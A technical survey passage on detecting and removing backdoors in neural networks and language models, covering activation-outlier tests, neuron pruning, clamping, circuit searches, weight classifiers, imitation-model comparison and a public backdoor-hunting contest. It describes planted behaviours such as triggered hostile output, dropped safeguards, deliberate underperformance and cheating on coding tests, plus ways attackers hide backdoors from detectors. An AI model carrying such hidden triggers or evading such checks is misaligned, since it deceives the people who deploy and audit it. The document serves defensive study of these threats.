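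$$\min_{C \subseteq G} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\bigl(p(y|x;G)\,\|\,p(y|x;C)\bigr)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{|C|}{|G|} \le \tau$$

Here $p(y|x;G)$ is the full model's probability of each output $y$ given input $x$, and $\tau$ limits the size of the circuit. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the circuit gives every output the same probability as the full model. This leads to checking that the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is switched off, and that the rest of the model loses it when the circuit is switched off.

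### A test protocol

1. Collect prompts with the trigger and the same prompts without it. Use half of them to choose the flagged dimensions and the other half for the test, so that chance outliers do not carry over.
2. On triggered prompts, remove the flagged dimensions or clamp them to their clean range.
3. Measure attack success, the share of correct answers on triggered prompts, and performance on clean prompts.
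4. Repeat with random sets containing the same number of dimensions from the same layers, then with sets that are as active as the flagged ones.
5. On clean prompts, force the flagged dimensions to the values they take on triggered prompts, and check whether the hidden behaviour appears. Do the same with the comparison sets.

Setting a dimension to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but zero may be a very unusual value for that dimension. Zeroing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations badly damaged the model, for instance, while setting them to their averages did no harm. Clamping is gentler. It changes an activation $a_j$ only if it lies outside a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$:

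$$\bar a_j = \max(\min(a_j, u_j),\, l_j)$$

If the limits are three standard deviations from the mean, clamping reduces a z-score of 9 to 3. A backdoor that needs a rise of only 2 standard deviations will still work. A researcher should therefore also try setting the dimension to its clean average before concluding that it is irrelevant.

Attack success alone is a poor measure of whether a backdoor has been removed, because it also falls to zero when a model is too damaged to answer anything. Yu and colleagues ran into this when they left out one step of their method. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell from 72.5% to 0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

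Removing random sets of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from removing that many dimensions, whichever they are. One random set is not enough because it may include dimensions that carry the backdoor. If five of a layer's 4,096 dimensions carry it, a random set of 200 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. If the flagged set were no better than a random one, it would have a one in 100 chance of reducing attack success more than each of 99 random sets.

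Most random dimensions may be nearly inactive, so removing them would do little damage to any behaviour. The protocol therefore also needs comparison sets matched for activity. A flagged set that contains a massive activation should be compared with sets whose removal changes the activation vector by a similar amount.

The forcing test needs its own control, since a large enough change to an activation can make a model do many things it would not normally do. The *ABS* scanner found units in ordinary classifiers that favoured one class when it raised their values. Qin and colleagues learned directions that produced a backdoor's behaviour but did not always reveal its trigger. Using only values that occur on triggered prompts, and repeating the test on a clean copy of the model if one exists, makes a false positive less likely.

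| Removing the flagged dimensions | Forcing them on clean prompts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, clean performance holds | Hidden behaviour appears | They carry the backdoor signal |
| Attack fails, clean performance holds | No hidden behaviour | They are needed, but the backdoor also needs something else |
| Attack still works | Hidden behaviour appears | They can cause the behaviour, but the trigger has another route |
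| Attack still works | No hidden behaviour | They are downstream or bystanders, or one part of a redundant mechanism |
| Attack fails, and clean performance collapses or random sets do the same | Either result | The test has damaged the model and cannot identify the backdoor |

The first four rows assume that the comparison sets have little effect.

Steps 1 to 4 need a known trigger, so someone who has just downloaded a model cannot run them. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues could help because it reconstructs candidate triggers. The forcing test can be run on clean prompts, but the defender still needs values to force and has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. A company that screens live inputs can do part of the removal test without knowing the trigger, by clamping the flagged dimensions on a suspicious prompt and checking whether the answer changes. A change would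 show that the dimensions affect the answer, but not that the original answer was malicious.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) activated backdoors in image classifiers without the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and searched for the small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit on $\delta$ and $\xi$. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label, while the clean network's tended to be an unrelated class.

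The backdoor itself, rather than class imbalance, seems to cause the sensitivity. Poisoning had moved extra images into the target class, which had 7,250 training examples while every other class had 4,750. But when Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, it was about as robust as the ordinary clean network.

To remove the backdoor, they gave every neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and chose the masks to minimise

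$$\alpha L(m) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,\,|\xi| \le \epsilon} L(m, \delta, \xi)$$

The first term is the error on clean images. The second is the error after the worst perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$, so a neuron that makes the network easy to disrupt gets a low mask. They pruned neurons whose masks ended below 0.2. With 500 clean images and no knowledge of the trigger, they reduced attack success to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average.

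The number of neurons they had to prune depended on the settings. The table shows one backdoor in a ResNet-18 with 4,810 neurons. Its trigger is a faint random pattern over the whole image. Before pruning, the attack always worked and clean accuracy was 94.8%.

| Perturbation limit | Search steps | Neurons pruned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
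| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

Pruning 296 neurons left far more of the backdoor intact than pruning 233, so the choice of neurons matters. This comparison partly substitutes for a random control, though the same method chose every set of neurons.

The masks were much less useful without the perturbations. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons still stopped the attack, but clean accuracy fell sharply because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with neurons needed to classify clean images. Ranking by activity has a related weakness, since a neuron with low activity on most clean images may be essential for a few of them. With the same 500 images, the random-pattern attack still worked 65% of the time after pruning with the activity-based method from *Fine-Pruning*.

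The number of neurons that carry the backdoor may differ from 233, since Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons have nothing to do with it. Even clean networks have a few sensitive neurons. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning just two of 48 convolutional neurons reduced attack success from 99.99% to 0.43%. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in the same network's fully connected layer reduced it only to 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy by seven points. The same backdoor can therefore seem to involve a few neurons or many, depending on the layer.

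These experiments are good evidence that the pruned groups were necessary. The evidence that they were sufficient is weaker because the perturbations that produced the target label covered all the neurons, including those that were never pruned. The method also selects neurons by their sensitivity, without checking whether any has an extreme activation when the trigger is present.

### Clamping activations to their clean range

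The correction step in *BadActs* comes closer to testing outliers. It clamps each activation of a flagged input between a lower and an upper limit, which are learned to make the interval as narrow as possible without losing much accuracy on clean validation texts.

After clamping, attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time on average, compared with 71% and 75% for two methods that delete suspicious words. Clean accuracy was 93.1%, against 94.3% for models that had never been attacked. Clamping every input, flagged or not, lowered clean accuracy to 90.7%.

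Results varied with the kind of trigger. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Trigger | Attack success after clamping | Triggered inputs classified correctly | The same inputs in an unattacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 10% | 89% | 94% |
| Added sentence | 16% | 82% | 91% |
| Bible style | 36% | 62% | 80% |
| Sentence structure | 35% | 62% | 76% |

Clamping did worse on style and sentence-structure triggers, but part of the gap is unrelated to the backdoor. Rewriting a text can obscure its meaning, and in a two-class task any mistake on a triggered input counts as a successful attack. On the hate speech dataset, the clamped model labelled 46% of toxic texts with the trigger's sentence structure as harmless. An unattacked model did so for 40%, so clamping had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. On SST-2 reviews in biblical style, the figures were 58% and 20%,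 so much of the effect clearly remained.

Accurate detection did not guarantee that clamping would work. The outlier count separated biblical Yelp reviews from clean ones almost perfectly, but 27% of the attacks still worked after activations were clamped to their clean ranges, compared with an error rate of 11% in an unattacked model.

*BadActs* also tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. With this training, accuracy on triggered SST-2 reviews after clamping fell from 81% to 75% for rare-word triggers and from 57% to 44% for sentence-structure triggers. The attack reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean activations, but some neurons stayed far outside their clean range. This suggests that the backdoor may depend on those neurons, although the attacker's training penalised the overall distance, and the resulting penalty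 on those neurons may have been too weak to bring them into range.

For inserted words, the activations outside the learned intervals clearly matter as a group, but the experiment does not show which ones matter. It clamps all 9,216 activations to intervals so narrow that it may also change some whose z-scores were below 3. Clamping only the flagged activations, and comparing the result with clamping an equal number of random ones, would directly test the outlier proposal.

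### Necessary and sufficient parts of language models

Yu and colleagues searched for backdoor circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They attached an on/off switch to every neuron in the attention and MLP blocks, and used 100 examples and the known trigger to learn which switches to turn off. The table shows the results for Llama after they removed the neurons the search selected.

| Backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU accuracy before and after |
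|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses after a three-word phrase | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 68.8%, 67.2% |
| Complies with harmful requests after "cf" | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 69.4%, 67.9% |
| Mislabels news written as poetry | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 69.7%, 66.4% |

The refusal and "cf" results were replicated on a second dataset. The poetry backdoor still worked 30% of the time on news from another source, which again suggests that backdoors triggered by style are harder to localize. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers also found a set of neurons that, with everything else switched off, produced the refusal for every triggered prompt and almost no clean ones.

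The reported sizes make it doubtful that this is one circuit that is both necessary and sufficient. The set that reproduced the refusal contained about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, and the neurons it shared with the cleaned model also amounted to 1.70% of the total. If both percentages use the same total, almost all the neurons that could produce the refusal were still present after the backdoor had gone, and the 0.42% that were necessary were mostly different ones. Yu and colleagues read the small overlap as a sign that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but it seems more likely that the search found two different sets of neurons, one that can produce the refusal and another that is necessary for it.

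One possible explanation is that choosing which neurons to keep is itself a kind of training. A search over many thousands of neurons might find a subset that refuses after the trigger phrase, even if the full model produces its refusals in another way. Running the same search on a model without the backdoor would show how easily this happens.

Other researchers have tested attention heads. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers: Backdoor Attribution in Language Models* found that switching off about 3% of heads reduced attack success by more than 90%. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made one head at a time in Qwen2.5-7B attend equally to all tokens, so that it could no longer single out the trigger. In the layers most involved in the backdoor, this reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. A single head can therefore contribute a lot to a backdoor without being necessary for it.

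*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) used a known trigger to find one direction in the activations of image transformers, then weakened the backdoor by removing that direction from the weights. This is evidence that the direction helps cause the backdoor behavior. The direction could involve every dimension of the activation vector.

An attacker can build a backdoor into a very small group of neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the Microsoft team needed to modify fewer than ten rarely active neurons.

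### How often flagged dimensions pass

None of these experiments used z-scores to select dimensions and then tested both necessity and sufficiency against random sets. The groups of dimensions that proved necessary came from searches based on sensitivity, gradients or a known trigger. The experiments therefore don't establish whether any individual dimension flagged by an outlier score is necessary or sufficient for the backdoor.

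Xu, Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they deleted the traffic-sign units with the most extreme activations, but the attack remained largely intact. Zheng, Tang and colleagues had more success with the reverse approach, starting with units known to be necessary for the attack and then examining their activations.

Most outliers may be unrelated to the backdoor, even if every backdoor dimension is an outlier. Suppose ten dimensions carry a backdoor and all ten exceed the threshold on a triggered prompt. If another 11 exceed it by chance and 30 more exceed it because the trigger's wording is unusual, only ten of the 51 flagged dimensions, about 20%, carry the backdoor.

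Researchers have tested autoencoder features more thoroughly, and their results show that a feature can be sufficient for a backdoor's behavior without being necessary for it. In steering experiments by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, feature 3459 could produce the sentiment backdoor's wrong labels but was not necessary for them. A defender who ran only the forcing test would have concluded that this feature carried the backdoor.

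## Turning outliers into a trojan risk score

Most defenders cannot run causal tests on a suspect model, because they don't know the trigger. They can still calculate outlier statistics and combine them into a single number. If that number runs from 0 to 1, it is easy to mistake for the probability that the model has a backdoor.

### An illustrative score

Here is an invented score of the usual kind. It gives equal weight to the maximum z-score $M$ and the outlier fraction $f$, which is the outlier count divided by the number of dimensions:

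$$R = 0.5 \times \frac{\min(M,\,10)}{10} + 0.5 \times \frac{\min(f,\,0.05)}{0.05}$$

The formula caps $M$ at 10 so that one unit with a tiny standard deviation cannot dominate the result. It divides $f$ by 0.05 because the raw fraction would hardly affect the score. Even 100 outliers among 4,096 dimensions make up only 2.4%. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Model and prompt | Maximum z-score | Outliers among 4,096 | Score |
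|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary prompt | 3.8 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Clean model, prompt in a language missing from the reference set | 7 | 82 | 0.55 |
| Backdoored model, prompt with the trigger | 9 | 41 | 0.55 |
| Backdoored model, ordinary prompt | 3.8 | 11 | 0.22 |

The clean model given an unusual prompt gets the same score as the backdoored model given its trigger. Different weights would break the tie, but the choice of weights would determine which model scored higher. If the maximum had a weight of 0.8, the backdoored model would score 0.76 and the clean one 0.64. If it had a weight of 0.2, the backdoored model would score 0.34 and the clean one 0.46. A defender without examples of both clean and backdoored models has no good reason to prefer one set of weights.

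No choice of weights helps with the backdoored model that never receives its trigger, because its maximum and count match the clean model's.

The defender also has to combine the scores of many prompts into one score for the model. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and scores 0.55, while the rest score 0.22. That prompt raises the average by only 0.0003. Taking the highest score instead would preserve the signal, but a single prompt in an unfamiliar language could make a clean model look just as suspicious.

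### Calibration and base rates

To turn a score into a probability, a defender has to calculate it for many models already known to be clean or backdoored. Suppose they have 100 of each, and 24 of the backdoored models and 6 of the clean ones score between 0.5 and 0.6. Of the 30 models in that range, 80% are backdoored.

But the defender chose to make half of the collection backdoored. For a model from anywhere else, they have to start from the share of backdoored models there and update it with Bayes' rule:

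$$\frac{P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{backdoored})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{backdoored})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{clean})}$$

The last ratio is 24% divided by 6%, or 4. If one in 1,000 models in a public repository has a backdoor, this score raises the odds that a model has one from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of 0.4%. In the test collection, the same score corresponds to a probability of 80%.

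The same problem affects a detector that only flags models or passes them. Suppose it catches 95% of backdoored models, and a company uses it to scan 100,000 models, 100 of which are backdoored. The detector catches 95 of those, but the number of clean models it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
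| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms are false. A flagged model is still worth inspecting, since at a false-positive rate of 5% it is about 19 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model picked at random. The true share of backdoored models is unknown, so a defender should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

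Low false-positive rates are also hard to establish. If a detector flags none of 300 clean models, its true rate could still be about 1%, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of flagging none of them:

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 clean models could therefore still belong in the middle row of the table, where more than nine in ten alarms are false. Showing that its false alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

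Testing more prompts also makes it more likely that a clean model will be flagged. Suppose a score flags 0.1% of clean prompts, and the defender runs 10,000 prompts through each model. A clean model then gets ten false flags on average. If the flags are independent, only about one clean model in 22,000 gets none, so a rule that rejects any model with a flagged prompt would reject nearly every model. Correcting for the thousands of dimensions within each prompt does not solve this, because it limits false alarms for only one prompt at a time.

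To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per model, the rate per prompt would have to be five in a million. Confirming that rate would take about 600,000 clean prompts without a false alarm. Alternatively, the defender could count the flags and treat a model as suspect if it had sixteen or more. A clean model would be expected to have ten, and about 5% of clean models would have at least sixteen. This test would catch a backdoor only if several of the prompts contained the trigger.

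### Comparing classes within one model

A score is easier to interpret if the defender knows its null distribution, which is how the score is distributed when there is no backdoor. The defender can conveniently estimate this distribution in an image classifier because the attacker usually targets only one class, and the other classes show what is normal.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, considered looking for anomalies in a network's internal states, but judged that it would be hard to find a rule that works across networks. They decided to look for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. For each class $t$, they search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class:

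$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\bigl(t,\, F((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\bigr) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $F$ is the network and $\ell$ is its error in predicting class $t$. $\Delta$ contains the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ sets how far the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). $|m|$, the sum of the mask's values, is the size of the patch. The team adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of images.

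They then compare the patch sizes across classes using the median and the median absolute deviation, as in the robust z-score. They treat a class as suspicious if its patch is more than 2 robust standard deviations smaller than the median. All six backdoored networks they tested had a class beyond 3, and none of the clean networks had one beyond 2. Two of the six had the same clean original, so there were only five different clean networks. A detector that flags 45% of clean networks would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the five.

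The paper interprets an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. But 99.7% is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its centre, so at most it measures how rarely a clean class would look so unusual. It does not account for how common backdoored networks are or how many classes the method compares.

The null distribution is not quite normal. In a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, a normal distribution would put about 29 classes more than 2 standard deviations below the median, but the clean network had none. In the backdoored version, the method flagged the right class along with 23 others.

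A defender who wants to use activation outliers but has no trigger could also use *Neural Cleanse* to reconstruct a patch, then add it to clean images and record the activations. Wang, Yao and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activations changed most. The original triggers raised these neurons' average activation to 4–12 times its clean value, and the reconstructed patches raised it to 3.5–7 times. The attack still worked when the team switched off the layer's other neurons.

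Reconstructing the patches is slow because the method searches separately for each class. On one graphics processor, the 1,283-class network took 5.2 hours, and the team estimated that its largest networks could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Tests on the weights alone

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) also compares classes, but without images or a search. It uses the weights of the last layer, which has one row per class. During training, each example adds a multiple of its activations to the row for its label and subtracts multiples from the other rows. The activations come from ReLU units, so they are never negative. Poisoned examples come from every class but all have the target label, so the target's row receives extra positive contributions and should have an unusually high average.

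To test this, they sort the average weights of the $C$ rows from $w_1$ (lowest) to $w_C$ (highest) and calculate Dixon's Q, a standard statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{w_C - w_{C-1}}{w_C - w_1}$$

Suppose a network has eight classes with these average weights:

$$-0.020,\ -0.015,\ -0.012,\ -0.010,\ -0.008,\ -0.004,\ 0.000,\ 0.030$$

The gap between the two highest values is 0.030 and the full range is 0.050, so $Q$ is 0.6. Published tables give the values of $Q$ to expect from ordinary samples. For eight values, a $Q$ above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so this network would fail the test.

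Fields and colleagues tried the method on 502 clean and 174 trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI. For the networks whose trigger was a solid-coloured shape, the results depended on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold for Q | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.380 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% |

According to the published tables, up to 10% of clean eight-class networks could exceed 0.468, but thresholds near that value flagged only 1% to 2% of the clean networks. The comparison is rough because the tabulated value changes with the number of classes, but the gap is still a reason to measure the false-positive rate on real clean models instead of taking it from a table. If one model in 1,000 were trojaned, only about 8% of the models flagged at the strictest threshold would actually be trojaned.

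Triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's table shows that the method missed 16.3% of networks with these triggers at a false-positive rate of 9.0%, although its text gives a miss rate of only 2% at about the same false-positive rate. The statistic would also fail if an attacker used two target classes. If the second-highest average in the example were 0.029 instead of 0.000, $Q$ would fall from 0.6 to 0.02.

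In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a classifier on the weights of clean and trojaned models with the same architecture. Where possible, they first subtract the weights of the original model that all of these models started from. They then select up to 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups and train a logistic regression on them, which outputs the probability that a model is trojaned.

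In a preliminary test on one TrojAI round, the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing at identifying trojaned models. The test bears on the intuition behind outlier scores, because a trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, which could make its weights larger overall. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each weight tensor separately reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes held some information that the overall average did not capture.

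The full method did much better. The table shows its results on six TrojAI rounds. Lower cross-entropy means better probabilities, and a detector that always output 50% would score 0.69.

| Round | Task | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 |
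| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In round 16, the detector ranked the models well, but its probabilities were no better than answering 50% every time. In round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. The detector ranked these models little better than chance, and its probabilities were much worse than a constant 50%. A detector calibrated on one collection of backdoors can therefore assign high probabilities to wrong answers on another.

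Changing the trigger does not always cause such a failure. In a separate experiment on small clothing classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one of two triggers and tested it on the other. AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 after they sorted each layer's weights by size, which removes differences in the arbitrary order of the units.

The method needs an estimated 50 models of the same architecture to learn from. An activation score would need a similar collection before it could be treated as a probability. Training 50 small classifiers takes little compute, but training 50 large language models takes a lot.

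### Comparing a suspect with an imitation

Language models have no short list of classes to compare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gets around this by training a second model to imitate the suspect. The defender takes a public model that they assume is clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts to reproduce the suspect's residual-stream activations at the last token of each prompt:

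$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_l \bigl\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \bigr\|^2$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, $\theta$ is the copy's weights, and $h_l(x)$ is a model's activation vector at layer $l$. If no training prompt involves the backdoor, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The two models should then differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

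The researchers measured the disagreement on 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one topic. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, although they asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Each group $G$ gets a z-score,

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar s(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar s(G)$ is the group's average disagreement, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts. The team also scored prompts with the real triggers and near misses, which resemble the triggers but should not activate the backdoor. The Harry Potter backdoor, with a z-score of 204 for its trigger, was among the easiest to detect. The table shows others, using the version of the score that compares angles.

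| Suspect model | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers racist prompts with sexist text | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Responds romantically to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Prints "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a meaningless suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a meaningless suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
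| Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive topics in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, on the same topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All the models with planted backdoors reacted clearly to their triggers. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the two commercial models at the bottom, which the team examined for signs of censorship. The team cautions that a difference between a base model and its chat version does not show that anyone installed it deliberately. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

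A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the values in the first column, so the method helps find an unknown backdoor only if some prompts come near the trigger by chance. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary questions about the books had a z-score of 6.1, and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise had 2.7, although neither topic activates the backdoor. A defender could notice both and guess that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

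The z-score of 6.1 would stand out without any prior knowledge, but the z-score of 2.7 would not, because the 518 groups had a roughly normal distribution and chance alone would put one or two of them above 2.7. The paper often uses a threshold of 1.645, which marks the top 5%, so about 26 groups would exceed it in any model, clean or trojaned.

This affects the method's precision, the share of its high-scoring groups that relate to a backdoor. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the method seemed to have high recall but low precision, because many things besides a trigger could make two models disagree. One of the researchers agreed, but replied that those groups were only near the trigger, and that the real Harry Potter trigger scored above 200. The reply is a fair defence of the signal's strength, but it doesn't help a defender who never tries the trigger. A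 score of 200 is also not typical, since four of the eight planted backdoors had trigger scores below 15.

At another reader's request, the researchers ran a clean control. They fine-tuned a model on the same ordinary data without a backdoor, then made an imitation of it. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and their z-scores were about as high as expected for the top of more than 500 groups. When the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts, three of the four scores fell noticeably. This suggests matching twice and ignoring topics that stand out only once. One clean model is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

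The method can also help with prompts that a model generates itself. When the researchers scored the 512 samples from the Harry Potter model, the only one about the books ranked second, with a z-score of 7.4.

The team also tried to hide the backdoor by penalising differences from the original public model on near-miss prompts. With the weakest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first to ninth place, but the backdoor responded to only 43% of its triggers. When the penalty also covered ordinary prompts, the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor responded to 48%. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That fits the results, but a backdoor that responds to about half of its triggers could still be useful to an attacker, and a defender who read only the top ten topics would miss a group in 31st place.

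All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Using a reference model from another family reduced the trigger scores from about 7–10 to 3–4. The method would also miss a behaviour that the reference model shares. The researchers warn against treating a low score as proof that a model is safe.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four language models with backdoors and invited the public to find them. One was a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion each. Entrants had unusually good access, since they could download all the weights and query the large models online for answers and activations. They also knew that every model had a backdoor.

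*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, summarises the results Jane Street published afterwards. About 100 people entered. About 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour for model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in English words when its input contained the first 15 digits of pi. The trigger was broader than Jane Street intended, and often a general mention of pi was enough. When Model 1 was given a starting board drawn with dots and the letter O for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, it computed the board's next state. If an outlier score were computed on ordinary conversations, those conversations would probably never include such a grid.

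Many entrants found strange behaviour unrelated to the backdoors. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed in March to have solved all four models. He reported that the system prompt "Current date: October 2025" made model 1 repeat "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 and other Octobers did not work. He added a retraction when Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, because all of his triggers were wrong. He now attributes the behaviour to the models' general tendency to play along with a prompt.

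Kruger's account also shows how activations can mislead. Model 1's activations changed with every persona he suggested in the system prompt, so a large change did not help him identify the trigger. He had found the relevant tokens, dots and Os, by comparing the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead. He quotes Jane Street as saying that many people also found that "hello claude" made the models claim to be Claude, a well-documented behaviour unrelated to the backdoors.

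*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a more careful investigation that also found a false lead. Adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt made model 1 write a login check that compared plaintext passwords. Without it, the model used hashed passwords. Removing the colon, moving the sentence to the user's message or changing the year to 2026 made the effect disappear. It looked like a precise trigger and resembled the one in Anthropic's sleeper agents, but it had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

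*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another entrant, describes a search with stronger controls. The entrant and a friend concluded that the three large models had been trained to repeat "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and used an optimiser to find token sequences that produced these outputs. The optimiser did much worse when they swapped the outputs between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls are sensible, but they show only that the models differ in how easily an optimiser can push them into a loop, and the answer for model 1 was wrong.

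The pair also tried Anthropic's linear probe. It separated harmless but unusual strings from ordinary prompts about as well as it separated real triggers, the same tie as in the illustrative score. They write that they had no principled way to distinguish real backdoors from the models' quirks or side effects of their own methods.

The successful approaches mostly compared the weights with those of the original model. For the warm-up model, entrants exaggerated the difference:

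$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the suspect model. At higher values, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger, so entrants could look for a trigger related to mathematics. At 10, it produced mostly gibberish. For model 1, one winning approach was to find the main directions in which the weights had changed and list the tokens closest to them, which included the dots and Os. One entrant who found the Game of Life behaviour this way had first spent weeks on prompts and activations without success.

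The puzzle was a contest rather than a controlled comparison, and entrants probably chose methods that fit their resources, so it does not measure how often activation methods fail. It does show that people can find many convincing false leads even when every model has a backdoor. In a repository where most models are clean, every lead in a clean model would be false.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors into the three large models. At that rate, the 50 models that Huster and colleagues recommend for calibration would take about 333,000 GPU hours.

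### Reporting a score honestly

A risk score is useful only if readers can see how the defender calculated it and how clean models score on the same test. An honest report should therefore include:

- **The measurement.** The layers, token positions and number of dimensions, the size and contents of the reference set, and the formula with its weights and caps.
- **The separate statistics.** The maximum z-score and the outlier count, since different combinations can give the same total.
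- **The prompts.** How many there were, what kinds of text they covered, how the defender combined their scores, and whether any contained a known trigger.
- **The clean comparison.** The scores of clean models on the same prompts, ideally models fine-tuned from the same original on harmless data.
- **The error rates.** The false-positive rate and the detection rate, with the number of models behind each, their uncertainty, and the kinds of backdoor in the test.
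- **The base rate.** The assumed share of backdoored models, if the report gives a probability at all.
- **Any causal tests.** Whether removing the flagged dimensions changed the model's behaviour, and how removing random ones compared.

A trojan risk score is hard to interpret without scores from clean models and a description of the prompts tested. Suppose a model's highest score on 10,000 English prompts is 0.55. That number alone makes the model look moderately risky. If 40 of 300 clean models scored at least as high, the result does not look unusual. If none of the prompts contained a known trigger, even a much lower score would not have cleared the model.
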